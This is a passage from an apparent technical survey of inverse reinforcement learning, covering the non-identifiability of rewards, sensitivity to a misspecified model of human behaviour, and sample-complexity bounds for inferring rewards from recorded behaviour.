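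Changing the signs of both r and λ reverses the explanation of a soft-optimal expert's behaviour. Q and V then change sign too, so the probability exp((Q − V)/λ) stays the same.

A second environment, which helped in the previous section, doesn't help here. If the bridge closes, a commuter who wants to save time and chooses well would move to the lane, but so would one who wants to lose time and always picks the worst option. Asking the commuter doesn't help either, because the answers are part of the policy, and an agent that always acts against its own wishes may also answer against them.

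A wrong guess about the agent's reward function can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. Whatever policy a helper follows on the agent's behalf, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the worst loss that any policy could cause under any reward.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

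Armstrong and Mindermann have the observer prefer the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, just as scientists prefer the simplest of the many theories that fit the same data. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Applying p to R gives π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few extra instructions turn a program for π into a pair that fits. One such pair consists of the planner "return π whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. Another consists of the planner "choose the action with the highest immediate reward" and a reward of 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action. A third puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward of the second. These degenerate pairs, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, all come within a small constant of the minimum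 complexity, so a preference for simplicity does not exclude them. It also does not exclude the reversal of the true explanation, which adds only two minus signs.

Unlike the theorem that every reward fits, the result about the minimum relies on a measure of simplicity, program length, which depends on the programming language. The true pair is the simplest in a language that encodes it as the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations above be short to write, although they admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The exclusion seems fair, since one would have to know the true pair to design such a language.

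Even a "small constant" difference in length can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. If a language has a short command for maximising and a longer one for minimising, the prior could strongly favour the ordinary commuter over the reversed one. But this advantage would come from the choice of language. A language with a short command for minimising would favour the reversed commuter, and no observed behaviour could correct this.

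Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is much more complex than the degenerate ones. This is the weakest part of their argument. If the shortest program for human behaviour works by first computing what people want and then how they pursue it, the sensible explanation is about as simple as the degenerate ones. They reply that a sensible explanation must also specify which actions are mistakes, and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted has to specify the size of each distortion. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants gave different answers, and some changed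 their minds after hearing an argument.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner takes no longer to run than π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the degenerate pairs above, but still allows a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

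### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

For the soft-optimal expert, assuming that λ is positive is enough to exclude the reversed explanation. Few people would object to this assumption, since it amounts to assuming that people do better at getting what they want than at avoiding it.

This does not exclude the reward function that rewards exactly the observed actions, under which the expert is perfectly rational. To exclude it, the observer also has to restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that the commuter cares only about minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because the observer cannot infer them from behaviour.

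Evidence about the agent's internal computation can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are below one half, she wants him to win. Reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names. A passive observer also usually cannot look inside the agent.

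The observer may also know the reward in some tasks and can use those tasks to infer how the person plans. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by Milliken and Hollinger, who estimated drivers' skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

### Learning the biases together with the reward

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated experts moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Some experts planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged how often a move would go astray, or discounted the future in a way that made a smaller, nearer reward tempting. They used a neural network as the planner. In one version, they trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. In the other, they knew no rewards, so they first trained the network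 to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

Each inferred reward was scored by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect using it, as a percentage of the maximum. The average score was 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% with the near-optimal start. Assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0%.

Without the near-optimal start, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was better at predicting what the experts would do in grids with new walls. For the optimal expert, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% with the near-optimal start. This is an experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the version that predicted better had inferred an almost useless reward. An observer therefore cannot detect the failure by checking predictions.

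The neural network was an imperfect planner. For the optimal expert, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% over all the experts and scored below 9% for two of the noisy ones.

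Other methods assume a particular source of error and estimate its size. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers the agent's memory limits from its actions, assuming that both agent and observer know how the environment works. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues on many psychological biases. In these experiments, a wrong model of behaviour could produce large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

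### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has unlimited data but a wrong model, and who may choose any reward that would produce the observed policy if the model were right. They ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

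They compare three models of the expert: perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), but computes Q as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. The maximum causal entropy expert is the soft-optimal expert of the earlier sections, whose Q accounts for its own later randomness.

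An observer who assumes the expert is perfectly rational needs that assumption to be exactly right. An assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be quite wrong and still be good enough for finding the best policies. The inferred reward identifies these policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. It can fail if the expert makes the same mistake most of the time, as often happens with a systematic bias.

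An observer who needs the whole ranking can use Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy with the wrong λ, but with no other error. Doubling λ only doubles the inferred rewards, so the ranking stays the same, and it reverses only if λ has the wrong sign.

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. The 2022 paper presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that nothing guarantees this. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are roughly unrelated. The theorem has three conditions:

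- The observer's model gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with the model's discount factor. All three models above do this.
- The observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, with γ₁ ≠ γ₂.
- In at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next.

Then the observer has no guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

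In a small environment from the same paper, an agent can go straight to its destination, for a reward of 0, or stop halfway. Going to the halfway point has a reward of −1, and going on from there has a reward of 0, so stopping is worse by 1. The agent's real discount factor is 0.9, but an observer who assumes 0.92 could infer rewards of 91 for going to the halfway point and −100 for going on. These fit the behaviour perfectly, because 91 − 0.92 × 100 = −1. At the real discount factor, the total is 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1, so an agent with the inferred reward would prefer to stop. The inferred reward is like a loan of 91 with a later repayment of 100, and a small change in how much the agent discounts the repayment can change whether the loan is worth taking.

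The true reward also fits in this example, and an observer who preferred rewards with small values would have found it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem is about the worst case, and restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For instance, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the observer would have to know that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

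They prove a similar theorem for wrong transition probabilities when the reward may depend on the next state. They also show that for any model in which policies vary continuously with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because it relies on agents that barely prefer one policy to another, and the distance counts a reversed preference as a total error even when the preference was negligible.

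### Agents whose preferences change with time

All of these models use exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), often describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before the purchase, so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

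Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and perfect rationality would infer from the naive person's behaviour that paying for an unused membership is at least as good as going straight home, even though the true reward for paying is −1.

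Even when the agent's discounting is known, the reward remains ambiguous. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping, which again leaves one free number per state. Unlike the ambiguity in the previous section, this one can matter even if the environment stays the same, because a helper may want to plan consistently on the person's behalf.

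The theorem covers environments that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which actions have some influence on which non-final state comes next. Suppose the helper discounts exponentially with factor γ, and the agent's weight on the next step, relative to the current one, is not γ. Then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies for the helper. In the gym example the relative weight is 1/2, so the theorem applies to every γ except 0.5. A helper who copied the person's discounting would avoid the problem, but would also copy the naive person's decision to go home.

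### When every expert falls short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how bad each demonstrator is, rather than modelling their mistakes in detail. The observer assumes that demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return by at most εₖ, and keeps every reward under which this is true. With several demonstrators, it keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. These limits are linear constraints on the reward, like Ng and Russell's, and adding another demonstrator can only shrink the set.

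Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator provides evidence against it. That demonstrator's limit must be tight as well as true, because a loose limit excludes few rewards.

One test used 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error measure was how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. With the new method, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the demonstrators' shared mistakes as if they were preferences. Another test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic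 tools. With all five demonstrators, the new method scored the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

The limits εₖ are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They exclude the reversed reward, under which competent demonstrators would be among the worst, but they cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they assume is worse.

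### Whether behaviour can reveal human values

Researchers who want machines to learn human values disagree about how much these results matter. Armstrong and Mindermann see in these results a version of Hume's point that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. They consider current methods "fundamentally and philosophically incapable" of establishing a reasonable reward for a human, however powerful the methods become. Skalse and Abate object on more practical grounds that any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong and small errors can have large effects, so guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. They recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

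However, people constantly infer what others want from how they act, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. An optimist would take that as a reason to build the same assumptions into the observer. Experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues suggest that even rough assumptions can help considerably, at least with simulated experts.

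A more ambitious approach is to derive the planner from a theory. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes resource-rational analysis, which treats many apparent biases as the best use of limited mental resources. If that were right, the observer could work out which mistakes to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann object that deriving the planner this way is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

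Both sides can accept the impossibility theorem. They disagree about how easy the extra assumptions are to justify, which varies from case to case. Hardly anyone would dispute that the commuter wants to save time. But if someone keeps buying gym memberships and not going, the observer has to decide whether the mistake was buying the membership or staying at home, and more records of the same behaviour won't settle that.

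## How much data is needed

The last two sections assumed the observer knows the expert's exact policy, which no finite record provides. In practice the observer has to estimate the policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and often has to estimate the transition probabilities too. A sample-complexity bound limits the number of observations this takes for a chosen error ε and failure probability δ. The upper bounds below are for particular methods, while the lower bounds apply to every method. Both usually describe the worst case, and an easy problem may need far fewer observations.

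The amount of data needed varies widely with what the observer is trying to find. An observer who wants any reward that fits a perfectly rational expert needs no data, because the zero reward always fits, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) note in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* Much of the theory therefore concerns estimating the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The observer can also just test whether a given reward fits, or use a rule to pick one reward from the set and estimate it. An error of 0.1 means something different for each of these targets.

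### The distance between two sets of rewards

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how well an observer can estimate the whole feasible set of a perfectly rational expert. The expert makes H decisions in each episode, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The distance d between two reward functions is their largest difference at any state, action and time. For two sets of rewards R and R̂, they use the Hausdorff distance:

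max{ sup over r in R of inf over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ in R̂ of inf over r in R of d(r, r̂) }.

The distance between the set of rewards that fit the behaviour and the estimated set is the largest distance from any reward in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. If it is 0.1, every reward that fits has a neighbour within about 0.1 in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set is within about 0.1 of one that fits.

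Their observer is not passive. It can pick any state, action and time, and it receives a sample of the next state and of the expert's action there. With S states and A actions, they prove that the hardest problems require on the order of

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

samples. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, H² replaces H³. A method that samples every combination of state, action and time equally often needs the same number, up to logarithmic factors.

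Those factors and the constants can be large. For 10 states, 2 actions, 12 decisions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 14,500 samples and the upper bound is about 3.6 billion. The theorems therefore give little help in deciding how much data to collect for a particular problem. They are more informative about how the requirement grows. For example, ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times the data.

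This lower bound counts only the data needed to learn how the environment works, since it holds even if the observer already knows the expert's policy. An observer who already knows the transition probabilities, like the one in the previous sections, does not need this data.

Restricting the possible rewards can make estimation harder. This can happen when the reward depends only on the state, which was one of the special cases in which a single environment identifies the reward. In an example by Metelli and colleagues, the expert's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one. If the observer estimates that probability as slightly below one half, the expert seems to prefer the bad state, and the estimated set of rewards is at least 1 away from the true set, however small the error in the probability. If the reward may also depend on the action,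 a small bonus for the expert's action can compensate for the error.

### Why a rare action makes the bound infinite

If the observer also has to learn the policy, Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert takes each action either never or with probability at least π_min. Even with known transition probabilities, the hardest problems then require at least

SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

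samples, when the policy may change over time. The error ε does not appear in this bound. As π_min approaches zero, so does the logarithm in the denominator, and the bound goes to infinity.

Two people can behave almost identically and still have feasible reward sets that are far apart. Suppose one commuter always takes the motorway, and another takes the lane instead on one morning in a million. If both are perfectly rational, they never take a worse action, so any reward that fits the second commuter must give both routes the same number. A reward of 1 for the motorway and −1 for the lane fits the first commuter, and every number is at least 1 away from one of those two values. The two feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart, and they would be just as far apart if the second commuter took the lane on one morning in ten.

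The two commuters' records are identical until the second commuter takes the lane. If the second commuter takes it with probability p each morning, the chance that it never appears in n mornings is (1 − p)ⁿ. No fixed number of mornings is enough for every p. To have a 95% chance of seeing the lane taken at least once, the observer needs about 3,000 mornings if p = 0.001 and about 3 million if p = 0.000001.

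The infinite bound depends on a strict model of the expert and on a distance that is not weighted by how often things happen. The strict model implies that a person who takes a wrong turn once in a million mornings is indifferent between the two roads, which is hard to believe. The soft-optimal model avoids this conclusion.

### How well a record shows the size of a preference

Under the soft-optimal model, a rare lane trip is a mistake, and its frequency shows how bad the lane is. The observer needs log π(a|s), which appears in the formula linking policy to reward, and estimates it from the share p̂ of n visits on which the expert took the action. If the true probability is p and the visits are independent, the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1−p)/n). The slope of the logarithm at p is 1/p, so the standard error of log p̂ is about

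√(p(1−p)/n) / p = √((1−p)/(np)).

For an action with p = 0.001, the error in the logarithm of the probability is 0.32 after 10,000 visits, because the record contains only about ten examples of the action. This means the probability is off by a factor of about 1.4 and the reward by 0.32λ. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 visits. The formula does not work after only 1,000 visits, because there is a 37% chance that the expert has never taken the action, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

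The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, but then the answer depends on that number. Suppose there are two actions and one of them never appears in 1,000 visits. Adding 1 to both counts puts its Q value 6.9λ below the other's, and adding 0.01 puts it 11.5λ below. The record itself gives only a lower bound on this gap. The observer can be 95% confident that the unseen action's probability p is below 0.003, so its Q value is at least 5.8λ lower, but the gap could also be 50λ.

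The same calculation shows how reliable a commuter should be for the observer's purposes. The two routes differ by 6.5 discounted minutes. If the observer knows λ, the standard error of the estimated difference is λ/√(np(1−p)) minutes. The table gives the results for ten years of 250 working mornings each.

| λ | Mornings in the lane | Expected lane trips in ten years | Standard error, in minutes |
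|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 4 | 0.52 |
| 2.7 | 8% | 207 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 21% | 535 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 42% | 1,049 | 0.81 |

The observer learns most from a commuter who takes the wrong road about one morning in twelve. A more reliable commuter makes too few mistakes to learn from, and at λ = 1 there is still a 2% chance of seeing no lane trip in ten years. A very erratic commuter makes plenty of mistakes, but a small error in the measured frequencies then produces an error of many minutes.

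With λ fixed, an action's probability falls by a factor of roughly 2.7 for each further λ by which it is worse, so the number of visits needed for a given standard error grows exponentially with the strength of the preference. An observer can therefore often measure weak preferences quite precisely from a record that shows only that the strong ones are strong. The rarity of much worse actions also affects gradient estimation, which a later section covers.

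### What a fixed record covers

A passive observer cannot choose which states to sample, so it needs bounds that depend on what the record happens to contain. Zhao and colleagues give such bounds for a perfectly rational expert and a fixed set of recorded episodes. They describe each feasible reward by a value function V and a penalty D:

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s')] − D(s,a),

where D is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. All of these quantities may also vary with the time step. The observer estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's set of actions from the record, then puts them into this formula.

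To measure the error, they keep V and D the same and compare the true reward with the estimated one. The error is how much an evaluation policy's expected future reward differs between the two, averaged over the states the policy visits. The guarantee covers the worst choice of V and D. Unlike the distance used by Metelli and colleagues, this measure gives little weight to states that the evaluation policy rarely visits.

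The record has to cover what the evaluation policy does. Let d_eval(s,a) be the probability that the evaluation policy is in state s and takes action a at a given time, and let d_rec(s,a) be the same probability for the policy that produced the record. The coverage constant C* is an upper limit on

(1/(HS)) Σ d_eval(s,a)/d_rec(s,a),

summing over states, actions and times, and counting 0/0 as zero. Take the commuter's single choice at the junction, with a record of the reliable commuter who uses the lane once in 666 mornings. For an evaluation policy that always takes the lane, C* is 666. If the record comes from someone who never takes the lane, C* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

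Their method needs at most about

H⁴SC* log N/ε² + H²SC*/(Δε)

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of value functions needed to approximate all those under consideration. Log N is at most about S, so the first term is at most about H⁴S²C*/ε². The second term contains the rare actions, since Δ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action it takes at all. It disappears if someone has labelled each recorded action as one the expert would or would not take, but a passive observer would not have such labels.

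They also prove that some problems require at least on the order of H²SC* min(S,A)/ε² episodes. The upper bound's dependence on accuracy and coverage therefore cannot be improved. The bounds differ by a factor of H², and by a further factor of S/A when there are more states than actions.

If the evaluation policy is the expert's own, the requirement falls to about H³SC* log N/ε² when ε is small. The assumption about Δ is no longer necessary, because the expert's expected reward hardly changes if the observer misses an action that the expert takes once in a million visits. Zhao and colleagues set C* to 1 when the record comes from the expert alone. By their definition, this is right for an expert who takes only one action in each state. For an expert whose actions vary within a state, C* is the average number of different actions taken per state, counting unvisited states as zero, and can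 be as large as A.

Their method also subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward wherever data are scarce, so that with high probability the estimate is never higher than the true reward for the same V and D. Without the penalty, later planning with the estimated reward would tend to favour places where the estimate was too high by chance.

### Which rewards a record can confirm or exclude

Even an endless record may leave out actions that the expert never takes, and an observer who doesn't know where those actions lead cannot tell which rewards make them worse than the expert's choices. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, accept this limit and study what can still be learned from the record. They consider an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time. They count a reward as feasible if the expert's policy earns the highest possible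 expected total reward from the starting states, so what the expert would do in states it never reaches doesn't matter.

The record is consistent with many sets of transition probabilities, which agree on the recorded actions but may differ on the rest. A reward certainly fits if it makes the expert optimal under all of them, and might fit if it does so under at least one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the rewards that certainly fit form the largest subset of the feasible set learnable from such data, and those that might fit form the smallest learnable superset. If the record covers every action in every state, both sets equal the feasible set.

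When the record comes only from the expert, the subset is disappointing because every reward in it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because the record cannot rule out that an unrecorded action leads to exactly the same next states as the expert's action. If it does, the two actions have the same future, so the expert's action is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high.

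This excludes every explanation in which the expert gives something up now for a later benefit. For example, the subset cannot contain a reward under which a student dislikes studying more than watching television but studies to pass an exam, because the observer doesn't know whether watching television would lead to the same exam result. The subset does contain the degenerate reward that favours whatever the expert did, but that reward adds little to a list of the expert's actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that knowing that one other action leads somewhere different is enough to allow explanations in which the expert passes up that action for a later benefit. An observer with a road map or a second record from a more exploratory agent can therefore learn much more.

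With a finite record, the observer may also misestimate the probabilities of the recorded transitions. A more cautious method considers every set of transition probabilities within a margin of error, which makes the estimated subset smaller and the estimated superset larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set then lies between the two, whatever the sample size. The observer can classify any proposed reward as fitting, not fitting, or undetermined by the record. This caution increases the required number of episodes by a term that grows with H⁶ and is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest step on the expert's path in the recorded data.

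### Testing rewards when there are many states

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, and a car or a helicopter has practically infinitely many. Reinforcement learning usually handles this by describing states and actions with a modest number of features and assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, estimating the feasible set still takes a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states in the worst case. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can sample its action in any state.

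Suppose a city has a thousand junctions, and the choice between left and right has the same features at each. If a perfectly rational driver always turns left, left is at least as good as right. If the driver turns right at just one junction, the two directions must be equally good at every junction. This makes the set of feasible reward functions much smaller, but an observer who has not seen that junction would not know to narrow it.

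The feasible set does not distinguish between rewards that are slightly wrong and rewards that are very wrong. In one example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup. Her true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1 respectively, so she always eats the muffin. Rewards of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup describe her almost perfectly, but the feasible set excludes them because they make the cake best. It also excludes rewards of −1, −1 and 1, under which she would prefer the soup.

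They therefore replace membership in the set with a score called reward compatibility. The score is the highest expected total any policy could earn under a proposed reward, minus the expected total the expert's policy earns under it. A score of zero means the reward fits perfectly, and higher scores are worse. The nearly correct reward scores 0.01 and the soup lover's scores 2. The observer chooses a threshold and accepts every reward that scores below it.

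The second half of the score is easy to estimate from a passive record, because the observer only has to add up the proposed reward along each recorded episode and take the average. The total lies between −H and H, so for a single reward fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of episodes:

2H² log(2/δ)/ε².

With H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,950 episodes, regardless of the number of states, S. For all rewards that are linear in d features, Lazzati and colleagues prove a bound of about H³d log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which also doesn't depend on S.

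Computing the first half of the score, the highest possible total reward, requires knowledge of the environment. Their observer cannot question the expert but can explore. In the linear setting, exploration takes about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes. When states and actions are few enough to list, about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes are enough to test any reward. The S inside the brackets disappears if the observer has only a few particular rewards to test. They prove that no method can do better in either of these last two cases, apart from logarithmic factors. An observer who already knows the transition probabilities can compute the highest total without exploring.

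Reward compatibility makes the problem manageable but does not resolve the ambiguity. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it is badly wrong about the soup. The person never eats cake or soup, so her behaviour cannot show how much she likes them.

In a later paper, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, drop the exploration and work from a fixed record. Such a record may not determine the highest possible total, because unrecorded actions could lead anywhere. They therefore define robust versions of the score, much as they had bounded the feasible set from inside and outside. When states and actions are few enough to list, the number of episodes required to estimate the transitions is about

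H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε² d_min),

where d_min reflects how well the record covers the environment. It is the smallest probability, among the combinations of state, action and time that the recorded policy ever visits, of visiting one of them. If the rarest has probability 0.001, it multiplies the requirement by a thousand.

The same bounds hold for an expert whose total reward falls short of the best possible by an amount within a known range. The observer then looks for rewards whose score lies in that range instead of near zero. The range has to come from outside the record, as in the work of Kim and colleagues on imperfect demonstrators. Many practical applications combine a fixed record with a very large state space, a case that Lazzati and colleagues leave to future work.

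### Estimating one reward

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) return to the soft-optimal expert and estimate a single reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer can compute optimal policies in the environment. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories, so halving the error itself takes four times as many trajectories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the recovered policy's also approaches the lowest value the model allows at a rate of 1/n. Earlier bounds on comparable measures of fit shrank only as 1/√n.

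These results don't require the record to cover every state. They are consistent with the calculation for rare actions because they measure error differently. They multiply the squared error in each direction of the weights by the curvature of the function that the method minimises, which is roughly how much an error in that direction would change the behaviour. For the commuter, the squared error in the difference between the routes is about λ²/(np(1−p)) and the curvature is p(1−p)/λ, so their product is λ/n, whatever the value of p. The estimate for a reliable commuter is just as uncertain as before, but that uncertainty counts for less in this measure.

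The error measure ignores any direction that doesn't affect behaviour, such as a dislike of rain, so the ambiguity described earlier remains. The guarantees also hold when the expert doesn't fit the model, but the estimate then approaches the weights that best reproduce the behaviour, which may not reflect what the expert wants. When the model is correct and the environment is deterministic, provably no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

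Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume that the reward is linear in known features, and they allow the data to come from one long trajectory, in which successive observations depend on each other. The observer first estimates the policy, then uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the family with one free number per state. Their bound on the error in this reward depends on the error in the estimated policy. If the observer must also approximate the environment, the bound has further terms for that approximation and for the numerical method.

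The method estimates the reward that the rule selects, which may differ from the expert's. The flat reward and the deposit reward in the earlier two-state example produce the same behaviour, so the method gives the same answer for both agents, and more data only makes that answer more precise. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge this and call the selected reward a canonical representative. They average the estimate's error over the expert's states and actions, so rare actions again have little weight.

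An observer may need only one number, such as the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded states when some other policy μ chooses the actions. If the observer plugs in a flexible estimate π̂ of the expert's policy, such as a neural network, its error carries over to the answer. Debiased estimators remove the leading part of this error, here by adding the average of μ(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 over recorded state-action pairs that were not used to fit π̂. The remaining bias is roughly the square of the relative error in π̂, so a policy estimate whose error falls only as n^(−1/4) can still give an answer whose error falls as n^(−1/2). Hao and colleagues cancel the leading error in a similar way when they solve the equations for two environments together.

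Debiasing does not make up for missing examples. If μ always takes an action that the expert takes with probability p = 0.001, the ratio is about 1,000 on one visit in a thousand and zero on the rest. The standard error of its average over n visits is √((1−p)/(np)), the same as before.

Whether an error in the estimated reward of a rare action matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. Suppose the reliable commuter, with λ = 1, faces roadworks that add five minutes to the first leg of the motorway. The difference between the routes falls from 6.5 to 1.5 minutes, and the commuter's share of mornings in the lane rises from 0.15% to 18%. An observer who overestimated the difference by half a minute, about one standard error after ten years of watching, would predict 12%, and one who underestimated it by the same amount would predict 27%. Before the roadworks, the same two errors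 would have given predictions of 0.09% and 0.25%, too close to the true share for most observers to notice.

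## Reconstructing the objective of an agent that is still learning

The reliable commuter rarely takes the lane now, but took it often when new to the job and still comparing the two roads. An observer who watched from the start would have far more lane trips to learn from.

Suppose a new commuter takes the motorway with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable parameter. The motorway is worth −23.5 and the lane −30, so the objective is J(θ) = −30 + 6.5p, and its slope is 6.5p(1 − p). At θ = 0 the commuter uses both roads equally and the slope is 1.625. If the commuter learns by gradient steps of size η = 0.1, the next value of θ is about 0.16. Anyone who can see both values can divide the change by η and recover the slope. The same works for an agent with any number of parameters:

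θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηgₖ, and so gₖ = (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η,

where gₖ is the agent's estimate of the gradient ∇J(θₖ). The estimate is noisy because the agent bases it on a limited number of trips, and the bridge may be jammed on more or fewer of them than usual.

The observer gets these gradients only at the values of θ that the commuter passes through. From 0 the commuter moves to 0.16, then 0.32, and so on, in steps that shrink as the commuter takes the motorway more often. At θ = 4 the commuter takes it on 98% of mornings and the slope is only 0.11. The commuter never visits θ = −2, so the observer never sees the slope there. An observer who knew the formula for J could calculate it, but the shape of J is usually what the observer wants to find out.

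### Using gradients from the wrong place

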